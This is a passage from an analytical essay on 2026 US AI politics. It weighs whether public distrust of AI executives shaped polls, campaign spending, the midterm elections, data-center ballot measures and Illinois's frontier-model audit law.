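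Two parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually want a mild federal law that preempts (overrides) stricter state laws, and some protection from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who thinks even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

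A cynic could reply that Anthropic had only recently settled on this position. In October the company proposed a safety bill that included preemption and defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, one of its senior policy officials retracted parts of the bill. Anthropic said it had always opposed preemption unless rigorous federal rules came with it, and state laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. The company may just have been clumsy, but the episode gave people who were already suspicious of it an example to cite.

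Anthropic had also made some sacrifices by then. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve future models, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wanted the law to impose. Lotz notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Karpf had observed in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

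So Anthropic did part of what Sacks had demanded and left the rest to a law that hadn't passed. One would expect this from a company that feared both the technology and losing to its rivals, though a company managing its reputation might do the same.

By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response to the call. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 to police themselves. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks. The discounting hypothesis could explain the lack of legislation if lawmakers ignored the warning because of who gave it. But an identical warning from university scientists might well have failed too, because Congress rarely passes major laws within eleven weeks, these eleven weeks included an election, and the president opposed the idea. PBS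 News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) blamed "political intransigence in Washington".

### Polls taken around the call

Several pollsters published results within three weeks of Amodei's first essay. The poll with the clearest dates, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast.

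*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in a poll Semafor published on September 16 said AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a September 30 Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

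In March, before the call, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about the pace of AI. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) includes an Ipsos poll from the same month.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | March | AI is moving too fast | 57% |
| Ipsos | March | AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
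| Gold | Published September 16 | AI is moving too fast | About 50% |
| Labow | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | Companies should slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% |

Comparing different pairs of rows could suggest that the call raised support for a slowdown by 20 points or lowered it by 16. Blue Rose and AP-NORC asked the most similar questions, and the share saying "too fast" rose by seven points from Blue Rose's March poll to AP-NORC's September poll. But Blue Rose offered "not sure" as an answer, and 15 percent chose it. Among people who gave an opinion, 67 percent said "too fast" in March and about 66 percent did in September. Blue Rose also uses online panels, while NORC draws its panel at random. Opinion about the pace of AI may have hardly changed.

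Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55 percent to 53 percent, a change well within the usual sampling error, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent. But this question wasn't well suited to detecting the effect of a call about runaway AI, which might change people's fear of catastrophe without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home.

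To measure the effect of the call, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question just before and just after September 12. Even then, other news would have affected the result. The July incident was still in the newspapers, and a junior Anthropic employee's warning reached a very large audience on X the same month.

### Whether voters thought the executives were sincere

At least one poll asked directly whether AI executives were honest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that 60 percent of the electorate, and 65 percent of swing voters, thought the executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The newsletter doesn't give the other answer choices, which matter because someone who suspected the executives of exaggerating might still pick "telling the truth" if the only alternative were that they had made everything up.

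Even so, 60 percent is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the discounting hypothesis. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 34 percent of people would distrust the leaders and also believe their warnings, which is almost half of those who distrust them. Priya, the accountant who gives no weight to anything executives say, would be less typical than one would guess from general polls on trust.

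One possible explanation, based on Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's research, is that some voters believed the warning because it went against the executives' own interests. But voters could also have agreed because they already thought AI was dangerous. In a Politico poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People who believe this will naturally say that an executive who warns of danger is telling the truth. The 60 percent may therefore show how many people shared the executives' fears, rather than how many the executives persuaded.

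In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Given how many adults distrusted the leaders of AI companies, at least 47 percent must have held both views, so at least 63 percent of the distrustful shared the concern about survival. The figures don't show whether the distrustful were more or less worried than everyone else.

Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development. By the same arithmetic, at least 81 percent of those who distrusted the leaders wanted the standards. In June, Verasight found that 43 percent thought the companies' proposed rules mainly served the companies. Together, these results suggest that many voters believed the companies' warning but didn't want them to write the law.

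Voters had little confidence in politicians either. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither.

### Campaign money

The industry's main campaign group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates). It began in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

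The group's donors had become a problem. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and an aide to Conway said he regretted giving. More than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign workers asked their party's leaders to refuse the group's money, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The group publicly said it supported "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", and it spent $200,000 backing a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. This suggests the group did not expect voters to share its dislike of regulation.

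Some of the money on the safety side came from the AI company Anthropic, which backed Public First. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote Senate Bill 1047. Tomorrow Together, a new safety group, announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave money to oppose Leading the Future.

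Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition "willing to outspend" the industry group, Leading the Future. The three amounts they list add up to $8.2 million, less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent, though they aren't complete totals for the safety side. A safer conclusion is that the industry's advantage had shrunk much more than people expected in 2025.

Anthropic's money makes it harder to describe the election as a contest between the public and the industry. Someone who distrusts all AI companies would have seen some of them funding each side. The money also makes Sacks's charge of regulatory capture more plausible, since Anthropic was helping to elect the people who would write the laws. But Wiener had written a bill in 2024 that Anthropic at first wanted to change, so he wasn't simply the company's candidate.

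### What the advertisements said

Most campaign messages about AI concerned money. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Democratic committee for House races mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground contests. It most often targeted Republicans who had "backed a bill to give data center developers $80b in tax breaks". Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their own ties to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

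A few candidates talked about severe risks. An advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, said that "we must slow down development of AI". El-Sayed's position was much stronger, but a voter who only wanted slower development could have voted for either candidate, so the result of that race is weak evidence of how many votes a warning wins.

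### How the candidates did

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and that safety groups had "won big". Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered.

Hashim nevertheless judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. His judgment carries some weight because his newsletter covers AI policy and advocates stronger rules, so he had reason to say the opposite. The polls support his view. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. Reuters and Ipsos found that 3 percent called AI the country's most important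 problem.

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories "at least partly" to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI probably affected votes through other issues, including the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the rich. Their view is close to The Information's. Suppose Dennis, the delivery driver who expects AI to shrink his paycheck, voted for a Democrat who promised to protect workers. He would tell a pollster that the economy decided his vote, even though his worry about AI had influenced it.

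Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of intense voters can have a disproportionate effect on elections. Gun control and abortion have seldom been top issues for most voters, yet people who care about little else have swung elections. This is plausible for a close race, but a group of less than 1 percent can't have changed many results in an election with margins as wide as these.

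The discounting hypothesis predicted AI's low ranking, since it holds that people will complain about AI but vote on other issues. But voters put the economy first in most elections, whatever they think of the people running AI companies. AI also ranked above crime in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, which would have been very surprising in 2022.

The control hypothesis's most relevant prediction is that industry money hurts the candidates it supports. Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina is weak evidence for this, because it was one race in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere they could. Much of the group's other recent money went to uncompetitive races, where it could hardly have changed the result. Its most expensive contest is, if anything, evidence against the prediction. It spent $8.2 million, or 29 percent of its total, opposing Alex Bores, a New York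 legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, and Bores lost his race for Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the money may have helped defeat Bores without gaining a vote against regulation.

There were too few comparable races in 2026 for a fair test, and campaign groups choose where to spend partly by guessing who will win.

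### Consumer groups and distrust

Consumer groups could argue for regulation even if voters didn't believe AI might cause human extinction. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told lawmakers in an April memo that anyone aligned with AI and the large technology companies was "on the wrong side of public opinion". The memo listed polls on children's chatbots, faked political advertisements, jobs, artists' rights and weapons alongside polls on slowing advanced AI.

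Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* unusually treats AI executives' warnings as evidence that their companies cared little about the public. It contrasts years of company warnings about catastrophe, lost jobs and strained power supplies with the industry's recent lobbying and what it calls "phony 'coalitions'". The argument hardly depends on whether catastrophe is likely, so people who think extinction talk is a sales pitch can accept the conclusion as easily as people who fear extinction.

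The memo overstates its evidence. It describes its findings as consistent across polls from the past decade, but the oldest poll it lists is from December 2021. It also says that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition". In the polling it lists, 17 percent of adults said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, while 40 percent wanted development to stop until the AI was safe and controllable. The memo also sets polls about distrust beside polls about regulation without showing that the same people gave both answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis of individual answers gives some reason to doubt that they did.

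Other groups used polls in a similar way. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose's March survey as a Democratic messaging document because the survey's last slide identifies which statements about AI increase support for Democrats. This is a fair criticism of the survey's purpose, but it doesn't show that the figures on the pace of AI are wrong. Those figures are close to AP-NORC's once people who weren't sure are left out.

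### Data centers

Opponents of data centers won more than anyone else who campaigned on AI in 2026. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on construction. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks saw this call as part of a dangerous "fit of pessimism".

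Opposition to data centers could help people who worry about severe risks, because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. Some campaigners tried to join the two causes. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) listed a stronger say for citizens over data centers alongside government tests, incident reports and a kill switch. Its script presented all these policies as necessary because AI companies weren't taking safety seriously.

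But the two causes can also have different goals. A town that rejects a data center over electricity bills gains nothing from a test for dangerous capabilities, and it may have no objection to the same building in the next state. Companies could build abroad, or even in space, which Musk said after the vote was "looking pretty appealing right now". Restrictions on data centers would also affect computers that run hospital software or stream films. A company short of computing power might cut safety research before it stopped training its next model.

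The data center measures are weak evidence that distrust of AI companies drives demand for control, because people have long opposed power plants and highways near their homes, even when they trusted the companies building them. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing votes on data centers with votes on warehouses or factories that would use similar amounts of land and electricity. If data centers did much worse, distrust of AI or its makers would be a more convincing explanation.

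### What risk-focused groups gained and gave up

Risk-focused groups gained allies with far more voter support than they had. Democrats signaled after the election that AI was a priority, and Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought the large majorities would reduce the need to compromise, though Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

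In return, the campaigners lost some control over which AI issues got attention. Senator Chris Murphy urged Democrats to campaign on the industry's political money and on data centers, and to "protect workers and kids". He could win on all of these issues without getting any rule about loss of control of AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect voters to judge the new Congress by how its AI policies affect their daily lives, and they think the pressure will divide Democrats, who won with many different kinds of candidates. Voters would see a smaller electricity bill every month, but they would not see the effect of a test that prevented a catastrophe.

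AI safety also risks becoming a Democratic cause. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were 22 points less likely than Democrats to say AI was developing too fast, although similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Republicans such as Rogers had broken with Trump on the issue before the election, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was urging his party to take it more seriously. Campaigners who spend heavily against Republicans may find it harder to keep such people on their side.

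Distrust may have made this coalition easier to build, since people who disagreed about extinction could agree that AI companies needed supervision. But political alliances often form against shared opponents, and labor unions, parents' groups and environmentalists had their own reasons to act. They could have worried about jobs, children or water without having a low opinion of Amodei.

### The Illinois audit law

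Illinois enacted its AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026, before the call for a slowdown and the September polls. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require companies to say what they are doing about catastrophic risks, and the Illinois law also requires a third party to check.

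The control hypothesis would predict an audit requirement, because an audit replaces some trust in a company with an outsider's inspection. The requirement also matches the polls unusually well. Verasight found 89 percent support for independent review in June, and in a 2025 Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 72 percent said independent experts should conduct safety tests. But legislators can require audits without suspecting anybody. Governments require even honest public companies to have their accounts audited, because investors can't tell in advance which companies are honest.

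There are other explanations for the law. Illinois could copy much of it from California and New York. Congress had passed no equivalent, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving. Anthropic also reportedly supported the Illinois bill. If so, legislators may have acted partly because a leading company had told them the rules were workable, which is closer to trusting the industry than to distrusting it.

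The best evidence on motive would come from committee testimony and floor debates. A legislator who demanded audits because a company had broken an earlier safety promise would be a clear example of distrust leading to regulation, while one who cited Anthropic's endorsement would suggest that trust in a company had led to it. The text of the law is compatible with both motives, so it only weakly supports the control hypothesis.

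The audits could also run into the problem that Karpf raised about evaluators if developers choose and pay their auditors. A federal law could override the audit requirement before the first audit. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that after the midterms, Representative Lori Trahan revised her federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set a minimum standard for AI laws. If Congress passes a minimum that leaves states free to go further, Illinois can keep its audit requirement.
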